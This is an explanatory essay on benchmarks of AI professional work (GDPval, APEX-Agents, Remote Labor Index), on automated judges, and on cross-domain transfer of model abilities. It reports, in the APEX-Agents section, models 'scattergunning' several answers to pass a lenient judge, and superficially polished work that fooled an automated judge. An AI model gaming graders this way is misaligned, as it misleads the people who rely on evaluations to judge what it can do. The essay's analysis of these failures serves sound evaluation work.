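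Claude Opus 4.1 was the first GDPval leader, with work that won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By February GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI wrote the test and sells some of the models, so an outside check would be welcome.

Some of the early losses had trivial causes. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced in 2025 contained stray black squares, which a better prompt eliminated. A few tasks have also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks require forecasts for dates that have now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

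Models may also have trained on the public tasks, or on very similar ones. Mercor had experts write 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the new ones, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The other four models listed there also did worse on the new tasks, by 9.5 to 17.9 percentage points. Mercor doesn't explain the scoring on that page, so these results can't be added to OpenAI's series. The new tasks may be harder, but a drop of this size is still a reason to discount high scores on tasks that anyone can download.

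The record of APEX-Agents is harder to follow. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% in February, and Mercor later announced that Gemini 3.5 Flash had taken the lead with 49.6%. But in July, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reported a new leader with only 43.5%. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that in early July they found some models giving several answers to questions that had only one, and removed those models' scores, which probably explains the lower leading score.

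Models could pass some tasks by "scattergunning", which means giving several answers in case one is right. For example, a banker valuing a company has to decide whether to use the median or the mean of a set of figures. A model could present both and pass, because the judge only checked whether the correct figure appeared. The revised benchmark has 240 tasks with clearer instructions and gives no marks for hedged answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on it, but the clearer instructions raised scores overall, so much of the increase from 43.5% may come from the changes to the test.

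By 22 November Gemini 4 Carbon was leading with 84.2%. Mercor doesn't state whether that is the share of tasks completed or the average share of criteria met. The two measures gave very different scores at launch.

In October 2025, Manus was the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, producing acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists no higher score or later model.

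Fable 5's result was first published as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so 16.1% corresponds to 35 accepted projects. If the other 22 had all failed, the rate would have been 14.6%. The current figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 accepted projects out of 240, which would mean that three of the missing projects were accepted later.

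The testers improved the agents' working conditions between the first results and the latest. The early agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better scaffolds and bigger budgets, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

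On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 met every criterion on three of the 91 tasks (3%) in June. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard for a revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, in early December with an Elo rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5, released in July, at 1653. Elo, a rating system from chess, ranks models only against one another, so both could still be failing most tasks. The independent ranking on GDPval tasks, which Opus 5.5 led in late November, also compares models only with one another and includes no human work, so it doesn't show whether they complete most tasks either.

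### Why did one month produce 74%, 30% and 4%?

The three February scores come from tests that differ in almost every respect. Most of the entries below come from Brand and Burnham.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder | Real freelance projects |
| Usual output | Office documents | Written answers | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
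| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones | Only what is needed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | At least as good as the expert's version | Every criterion met | At least as good as the freelancer's version, and acceptable to a client |
| Judge | Human experts | A language model | Human judges |

GDPval (74%) and the Remote Labor Index (4%) differ in where their tasks come from and in what the agent has to produce. In both, a person compares the machine's version with a professional's. Both also give the agent only the files it needs, so messy files can't explain the gap between their scores. Task length doesn't explain the order of the scores either, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and the middle score.

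The kind of output probably matters most. A language model writes text directly, and it can create a spreadsheet or a slide deck by writing a short program. One of the public projects, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, needs specialised software and good visual judgement. The agents worked on Linux computers, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use free alternatives. At first they also had only an hour per project. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the testers extended the time and installed more software, so poor working conditions were not the main obstacle.

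Real commissions may also contain awkward details that an expert would leave out when inventing a task. The effect of these details is hard to separate from the effect of file types, because no benchmark has both real and invented projects of the same kind.

The standard of success matters more when comparing GDPval with APEX-Agents. In GDPval, an expert comparing two memos can prefer the machine's despite a mistake if the human's is worse overall, whereas missing one rubric criterion is enough to fail a task in APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold hurt the models' performance by giving them 79 tools to manage, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming functions the models could already use.

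Later results show that a model's score can depend heavily on the test, even within professional services. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents but only 27.4% on a set of 1,749 legal tasks that lawyers built for the legal software company Harvey. The Harvey tasks cover 24 practice areas and call for finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Both scores appear on the same Mercor page.

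### A ring that a client would refuse

In one of the freelance projects, a client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise stone, a long oval with a point at each end. The client supplied a reference photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold.

The Center for AI Safety considers Fable 5's ring much better than anything earlier models had made. The pictures could pass for a jeweller's at first glance, but up close the prongs that hold the stone are rounded and crude. The client is keeping the design and changing the stone, so the new setting is most of the job. A marquise stone chips easily at its points, which jewellers often protect with V-shaped prongs. A goldsmith would have to remodel the setting before making the ring, so a client who had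 paid for these pictures would still have to pay someone else to design it.

The other two Fable 5 projects that the Center for AI Safety shows would also be unacceptable as finished work. One is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice-over. The other is a floor plan of a flat with pictures of its redesigned bathroom. Both are clearly better than what earlier models produced, but the automation rate doesn't reflect this because a project that goes from terrible to nearly good enough still counts as a failure.

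Early agents failed in more basic ways. In Scale AI's analysis of the first tests, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes looking like a child's work, and 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too soon. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, such as a house whose design changed between views. A project could fail in several ways at once. The agents succeeded at some creative work, mainly making sound effects, separating a singer's voice from a recording, and creating logos and advertisements. They also succeeded at some reports and data retrieval. Their abilities in 2025 therefore differed considerably even between creative fields, such as illustration and audio engineering.

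### Can an AI judge replace the human ones?

Judging a freelance project by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it. The agent opens the human's and the machine's versions of a project in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the machine's. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the work from four earlier models. The researchers set the agent's threshold to accept about the same share, then gave it work from two newer models.

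| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

The judge's close match on the earlier models is no evidence that it worked, because the researchers had tuned it to match on those models. Its errors on the newer models are more informative. As models improve, more of their failed work looks good on the surface, and the judge was poor at detecting the flaws in such work.

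GPT-5.5's bathroom project shows how this can happen. The client wanted pictures made from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with an untextured, misshapen 3D model that did not match it. To notice these faults, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around. Operating that kind of software is one of the things agents do worst, so an agent that can't do the work will often be unable to check it.

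The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the same order as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can therefore help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last, but an employer can't use it to decide how much work to hand over.

The judge in APEX-Agents has the easier job of checking single criteria, but it still passed some scattergunned answers. Bennett and colleagues labelled 1,407 rubric items by hand and used them to improve the judge's instructions. The new judge is much better at spotting hedged answers, but it wrongly fails 8.0% of items that deserve to pass, up from 5.3%. If such errors were independent, flawless work on a task with three criteria would fail about 22% of the time.

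GDPval's automated grader, which chooses between two whole documents, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore don't treat the grader as a full substitute for human experts.

Human judgement has its own uncertainties. Scale AI reports that the judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, which sounds far better than the experts on GDPval. But nearly all the projects failed at first, and that makes agreement easy. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time:

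$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

The high figure confirms that judges agree most of the work is unacceptable. It is weak evidence that they would accept the same projects, and agreement on which projects to accept will matter more as the automation rate rises.

### Do small errors add up?

Many professional tasks fail if any one part is wrong, so small errors compound as they do over the shots of a film. If a system meets each of $k$ requirements independently with probability $p$, the probability of meeting all of them is

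$$P = p^{\,k}$$

A system that meets each requirement 95% of the time will complete 60% of tasks with ten requirements but only 8% of tasks with fifty. To complete half of the tasks with fifty, it would need to meet each requirement 98.6% of the time. A stage plan for a band could easily have several dozen requirements.

This compounding may help explain why a model that does well on most of a rubric rarely gets everything right. One result from AA-Briefcase fits this pattern. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed no source files and about 40% of those that needed five or more. A model with a 94% chance of finding and using each file correctly would show roughly this decline over five files. Artificial Analysis also found that the stronger models mostly failed by missing requirements, including some buried in the files, while weaker models often submitted unusable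 work or none.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If longer projects contain more requirements, success should fall with length. With a 5% chance of a fatal error in each hour's worth of work, for example, a two-hour project would succeed 90% of the time and a thirty-hour project 21% of the time. The Center concluded that a "time horizon", which rates a model by the length of human task it can do, doesn't suit this mixture of work.

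GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes. Grouping them by length leaves a handful in each group, so a gentle decline could go unnoticed, though one as steep as in the example would be hard to miss.

The more likely explanation is that human hours are a poor guide to how many things a machine can get wrong. Transcribing a piece of music may take a skilled person little time, but current models can't do it reliably. Digital art and programming can take people many hours, yet models do some of this work in minutes. Placing 200 trees in a digital landscape by hand takes a person a long afternoon, while a program can repeat one correct instruction 200 times. Agents can also find and fix their mistakes, especially when a second agent criticises the work.

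The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful. An agent that can't operate a 3D program will fail every requirement that depends on it, while one that can may meet them all. APEX-Agents allows a check, because Bennett and colleagues ran each task four times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four runs in 56.3% of tasks. If every run had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 87%, but no model scored above 68.6%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks.

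Predictable failure is better for users than random failure because a firm can learn which tasks a model handles reliably and keep the others for people. Firms can't sort tasks perfectly, however, because models also solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. In some of these cases, the agent read the project's messages on the successful run but never opened them on the failed one.

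### From tasks to whole jobs

In all four tests, the agent receives a finished request, works alone and submits its result. An architect would normally ask the client what she dislikes about the old bathroom, show her a sketch and revise it based on her reaction. The freelance projects come with a written brief, but conversations like these may have produced it. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests in GDPval so that models had to work out more of the context, performance fell.

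Finding out what a manager wants is a separate skill from acting on it. The revised APEX-Agents benchmark hides some of a firm's preferences in emails and documents, and its instructions mention that such information may be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93.1% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so on only about 15%. Those two models scored considerably higher when they did search, so they could evidently use the information once they had it.

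A job also continues from one week to the next. AA-Briefcase comes closest to this, with tasks that build on one another over several weeks, but the model starts each task without its own earlier submissions. A mistake in the first week's sales forecast therefore can't spoil the fourth week's board presentation, as it could in an office, where the person who made the forecast would also have to explain the mistake.

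Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) applied the standards they expect of colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This score includes partial credit, so a manager could not necessarily have used 65% of the results. It is still a large advance on an earlier attempt, in which AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher set from his own job.

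Brand and Burnham expect that people would still plan the work, delegate it and check the results even if systems scored perfectly on these benchmarks, much as programmers now do with coding agents. How much time this saves depends on the success rate. If checking a result takes an hour and a person has to redo every failure from scratch, a seven-hour task takes the person about two hours on average when the machine's work is good enough 85% of the time. A 29-hour freelance project with a success rate of 15.8% still takes about 25 hours.

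Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit on every freelance project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 when a person did the work. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall. The hour of checking may be harder to reduce, because the checker has to open the 3D model as well as look at the picture.

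## Does ability in one field carry over to another?

Models that score well on one test usually score well on others. This could reflect a general ability that carries over between fields, but the same pattern would appear if developers trained their larger models on more of everything. Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in another provide better evidence.

### Tests that rise and fall together

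People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary also tends to do better than average at spatial puzzles. The average correlation between different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

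Burnell, Hao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 29 language models, including versions of GPT-3, and found an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023). Ilić and Gignac found a higher average, 0.73, across 12 tests with 591 models (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023).

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce such correlations. With a single factor, the score of model $m$ on test $t$, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

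$$z_{m,t} = \lambda_t\, g_m + e_{m,t}$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's general ability. The loading $\lambda_t$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $e_{m,t}$ is whatever else affects this model on this test. If these leftovers are unrelated to one another and to $g$, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. That makes it possible to work backwards from correlations to loadings. These are the correlations for three of Ilić and Gignac's tests:

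| | Word problems | Statistics and algebra | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Statistics and algebra | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |

For three tests, the square of the first loading is

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

For word problems, this gives a squared loading of 0.80 × 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.68 for history and 0.94 for statistics and algebra. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test that the factor explains, so one factor would explain an average of 77% of the variation in these three tests. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor explained 65.6% of the variation across all 12 tests.

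That is more than in people, but the tests given to the models were also more alike. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability or asked for a long piece of work. The tests were also long enough that chance had little effect on the scores. On the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that structure didn't fit the data, so they settled on the general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They avoid calling the general factor intelligence because it may reflect achievement, their term for what the models have learned.

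Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain the models' scores, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and plain language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), so the same training may help one ability and harm another. However, the three factors fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with only 29 models, many of them closely related.

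All of these tests have answers that a program can mark. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* compares finding a general factor in such tests to finding the same patch of pavement every time you look under the same streetlight. The essay argues that clear problems and vague ones, such as how to live a good life, need unrelated abilities. Its objection to the tests is sound, but the tests can't support this stronger claim either, because they include no vague problems to compare with the clear ones.

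### Models trained on more of everything

A strong general factor can appear in models' scores even when ability in one field doesn't carry over to another. Suppose developers train models on law, mathematics and fiction, and each model's score in a field depends only on how much training it had in that field. If developers with more money buy more training in all three, their models will score higher in all three, and the scores will be correlated across fields.

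| Model | Law | Mathematics | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest budget) | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| D (largest budget) | 80 | 80 | 40 |

The average correlation between fields is 0.81, well above the figure for people. But if D's developer now trains it further in mathematics, only its mathematics score will rise. The table also shows that a strong general factor is compatible with uneven scores across fields, since every model, including the one that is best in every field, scores lowest in fiction.

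Part of the correlation among real models comes from their size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 tasks from a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. After he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Size accounted for 52% of the variation on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about liars.

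A conventional factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns considers this factor a proxy for model size. That seems too strong, since size accounts for a little under half of the differences between models' scores on it. When he included size in the analysis and allowed for scores that level off near 0% and 100%, he found three factors instead, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

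The remaining correlation of 0.48 could be a sign of transfer, but it could also come from differences in training that the parameter count doesn't measure. A developer can train a small model on an enormous amount of text, or post-train a model well in a dozen fields. Either would raise many scores together without changing the model's size.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index goes further and gives each model a single number, so that it can compare models which have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has an ability $C_m$, and each test has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

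$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

The index summarises progress well, but it can't be evidence for a general ability, because its formula assumes one. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found that one dimension explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. A second dimension separated Anthropic's Claude models from other models, because they were relatively strong as agents and weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI left open whether the main dimension exists because skills generalise or because developers work on all the tests at once.

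Dhar and colleagues suggest doing without a hidden intelligence altogether. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$ and $Q$ says how often each task comes up. This suits an employer who only wants to know how much of the work a model can do. It gives the same result for a model trained separately on every task and for one that learned half of them by transfer, so it can't distinguish coverage from transfer.

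Correlations can't rule out transfer either. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared six older models on 1,000 bar-exam questions and 240 reasoning items, and concluded that transfer between law and general reasoning is limited. They didn't train any models, and with only six to compare, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

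### Training in one field, testing in another

Learning theory gives some reason to expect transfer. Dhar and colleagues derive an upper limit on a model's average error when it trains on $n$ tasks instead of one, and the limit shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so it would be about five times smaller with 25 tasks. But the result only covers new tasks drawn from the same range as the training tasks. It offers some assurance about how a model trained on 25 kinds of contract would handle another kind, but none about how well it would write a sonnet.

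The experiments on language models compare two ways of training. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts, using verifiable rewards.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that developers had trained further on reasoning. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics did not show similar gains in other areas. Because the published models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also did well on tests outside mathematics, whereas supervised training often made the model lose general abilities.

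Supervised training also changed the model's internal workings and word choice more than reinforcement learning did, which plausibly explains the difference. A model that copies another model's solutions has to adopt an unfamiliar way of writing and may overwrite useful habits in the process. With reinforcement learning, the model starts from its own solutions, so it has less to change.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller step with a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the model's play under the new rule, while supervised training made it worse. The researchers still needed some supervised training first, to get the model to answer in a form the checker could read. Changing a rule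 in the same game is far from moving to a new profession, but a model that can't adapt to the rule is unlikely to manage the move.

Transfer through reinforcement learning also depends on which field is tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled problems in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other fields, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables only when trained on the same field. The researchers point out that models' initial training includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the other three.

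If that is the reason, some apparent transfer may consist of recovering what the model had already learned. Training on mathematics might teach it to work through problems carefully, which helps in physics because its initial training included a great deal of physics. This kind of transfer would be useful, but it would help less in fields the initial training barely covered, and not at all in fields it left out.

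The initial training can itself produce some transfer. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues compared models trained with and without computer code among the text. The models trained with code scored up to 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% higher on knowledge of the world. The gain in writing code was far larger, with scores twelve times as high.

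These studies used models much smaller than today's leading systems, and most of the tests had answers that a program could check. None of the studies examined whether training on mathematics improves a model's short stories.

### Games without instructions

Another approach is to test a model on something it can't have practised exactly. ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reports that the best model at release scored 0.5%.

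By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It had scored 99.9% with a scaffold that has features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, meaning the material available to it at each step. Both scores appear in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9%, in a table that also gives 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote states that OpenAI's scaffold changes two settings and that the changes do not specifically target this test.

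Both scaffolds used the same model, so training can't explain the 37-point gap between them. A player that forgets what a lever did three rooms ago will waste actions however well it reasons, so better handling of earlier information could plausibly explain much of the gap. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, but 99.9% is just as relevant for deciding what the whole agent can do, provided that a customer gets the same scaffold.

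Even a score of 62.7% is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it is weaker evidence that ability transfers from distant fields. Although the hidden games are new to the model, their general form has been public for months, so a developer could build thousands of practice games in the same style. OpenAI's footnote describes the scaffold's settings but not the training data.

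Success at the games also doesn't carry over to every other field. The model that scored 99.9% on them completed 41.4% of the work in a test of office automation.

### Where GPT-6 Astra improved

OpenAI's table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in many fields, so it shows which fields' scores changed together. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across fields, because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points. The last column of the table below therefore shows how much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and a perfect score Astra closed. In office work, GPT-5.6 Sol was 81.9 points short of a perfect score, and Astra gained 23.3 points, closing 28% of the gap.

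| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scores of string quartets | 19% | 84% | 80% |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% | 75% |
| Finding items on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 76.9% | 92.7% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| Moving databases | 42.7% | 63.9% | 37% |
| Automated office work (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
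| Data science | 30.5% | 40.9% | 15% |
| Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

The string-quartet test measures how accurately a model turns printed music into a form that software can use. OpenAI scores it as 1 minus an error rate based on how many corrections the result would need. Because the test covers only reading music, a high score is not evidence that Astra can compose a quartet.

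The fields would probably have improved more evenly if the only change had been an increase in one general ability. Two science tests are at opposite ends of the table, and so are two kinds of design. Computer-aided design tasks have a correct shape, and a program can presumably compare the model's version with it. OpenAI doesn't describe its own design tasks, but most design work depends partly on taste.

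An overall score hides these differences. OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 on an Artificial Analysis index that combines several tests, and its predecessor at 60.9, so anyone who looked only at that index would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

OpenAI writes that Astra combines better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". One would expect such training to produce the large gain in office work, which suggests coverage, meaning that the model improved at a kind of work the company trained it for. The string quartets are harder to explain. OpenAI may have trained Astra on printed music, which would also be coverage. Or better vision in general may have helped, since Astra also got much better at finding small items on a screen, and that would be transfer from one visual skill to another.

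The table can't show whether ability in one field carries over to another, because Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its initial training and reinforcement learning as well as its training for office work, and OpenAI doesn't list what any of these contained. The company also chose which tests to publish, ran them itself, and reported the best result at any level of effort. Four of the table's ten tests (moving databases, data science, design and medicinal chemistry) are internal to OpenAI.

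### Ten abilities and a time for each field

"A Definition of AGI" (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes an uneven profile of machine abilities. It divides general cognitive ability into ten parts worth 10% each, using the same theory of human intelligence that Ilić and Gignac used to classify their tests. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
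|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with a similar profile could solve a difficult equation in the morning and not remember it after lunch. Mathematics and reasoning improved the most between the two columns, while long-term memory and speed did not improve.

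The equal weights are a convention. Most office work would suffer more from a lack of long-term memory than from a lack of hearing.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide a missing ability behind a strong one. For example, they may give a model that can't form lasting memories a very long record of earlier work. Similarly, in Codex, OpenAI's software for programmers, Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier sessions. For a client, this may be as good as memory. But the software around the model provides it, so the model's own abilities could remain as uneven as before while the agent's work becomes more even.

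METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures abilities in time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. To calculate it, METR fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is 50%.

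METR's main tasks come from software and research, but in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) it estimated time horizons for other fields from published test results. In mid-2025, the horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. A model that could handle a 100-minute programming task would have managed a task of one to two and a half minutes on an unfamiliar website.

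Horizons in these fields were growing at similar rates, with doubling times of two to six months in the software and reasoning group. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon every 20 months. Similar growth in several fields could come from transfer or from heavy investment in all of them. METR also treated the individual estimates as noisy because most of the tests lacked good records of how long people take.

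The absolute figures are out of date. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, so the gap between programming and screen work may well have narrowed. METR's software tasks also no longer measure the best models reliably, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) METR warned against relying on its estimates above 16 hours. A time horizon also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for machines, but on the Remote Labor Index success hardly depended on how long the work had taken freelancers.

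### Why some fields improve faster

Verifiable rewards explain part of the pattern. A program can check whether a database still works after a model has moved it, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a brand identity.

The experiment with logic, simulation and tables suggests that a checker isn't enough if a model has too little to practise on. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code along with its history of corrections. Most office work leaves no such record outside the firm, so developers have to build simulated offices or pay professionals to write tasks. These obstacles are mainly a matter of cost, so we would expect a model's scores on office tests to rise a lot once its developer decided to pay.

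Strong transfer seems most likely in vision and software use, because many fields rely on them. Designers of furniture, jewellery and buildings, for example, all use 3D programs. A model that gets better at reading screens should get better at using any program with an on-screen interface, including programs that no developer used in training. But a model can see a badly designed poster clearly without knowing how to improve it, and the small gain on OpenAI's design tasks is consistent with this.

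Literary prose has a different problem, because its training signal can reward the wrong thing. *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (Sun, 2026) summarises the journalist Jasmine Sun's March 2026 investigation for The Atlantic into why language models write badly. One person paid to evaluate machine writing told her that the job included counting exclamation marks to judge tone and grading fan fiction on its "factuality". A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid whatever lowers its score, which produces the safe prose that the trained readers in the fiction experiments disliked.

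Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, by a researcher who trains language models, describes how the same problem arises in training. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, which are easier to measure. They average the preferences of many raters, which removes quirks that some readers would love and others hate. Raters often earn a fixed sum per answer, so they have a small financial reason to prefer text they can read quickly. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics, while a good essay usually takes a position.

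The researcher thinks that models have more stylistic range but less reliability before post-training. If so, training a model to be a better assistant would weaken its ability to write novels, so the transfer between these abilities would be negative. This view comes from professional experience, not a controlled experiment, but it agrees with the negative correlation that Burnell and colleagues found between instruction training and predicting text.

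Sun expects evaluation to be the easiest problem to solve, because a company could hire better judges. She cites *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), a study in which literary agents, professors and writing students drew up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether a story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate. She reports that both the experts and the language models that used these criteria as judges reached a high level of agreement. But in the study, none of the models tested as judges had a positive correlation with the experts. Those models are now old, and later ones may judge better, but the study doesn't show that a developer could hand the judging over to a machine.

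Money may be the larger obstacle. According to Interconnects, no developer will give up ability in mathematics and programming for slightly better prose, because writing is not an especially lucrative market. GPT-4.5 wrote somewhat better than OpenAI's other models, but OpenAI withdrew it soon after its release because it was slow and expensive to run. The researcher expects that someone will eventually pay for a model built only for writing, at a cost he calls "not untenable", though he doubts it would match the best human writers within a few years. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books improved its prose, which also suggests that ordinary post-training limits the quality of models' prose.

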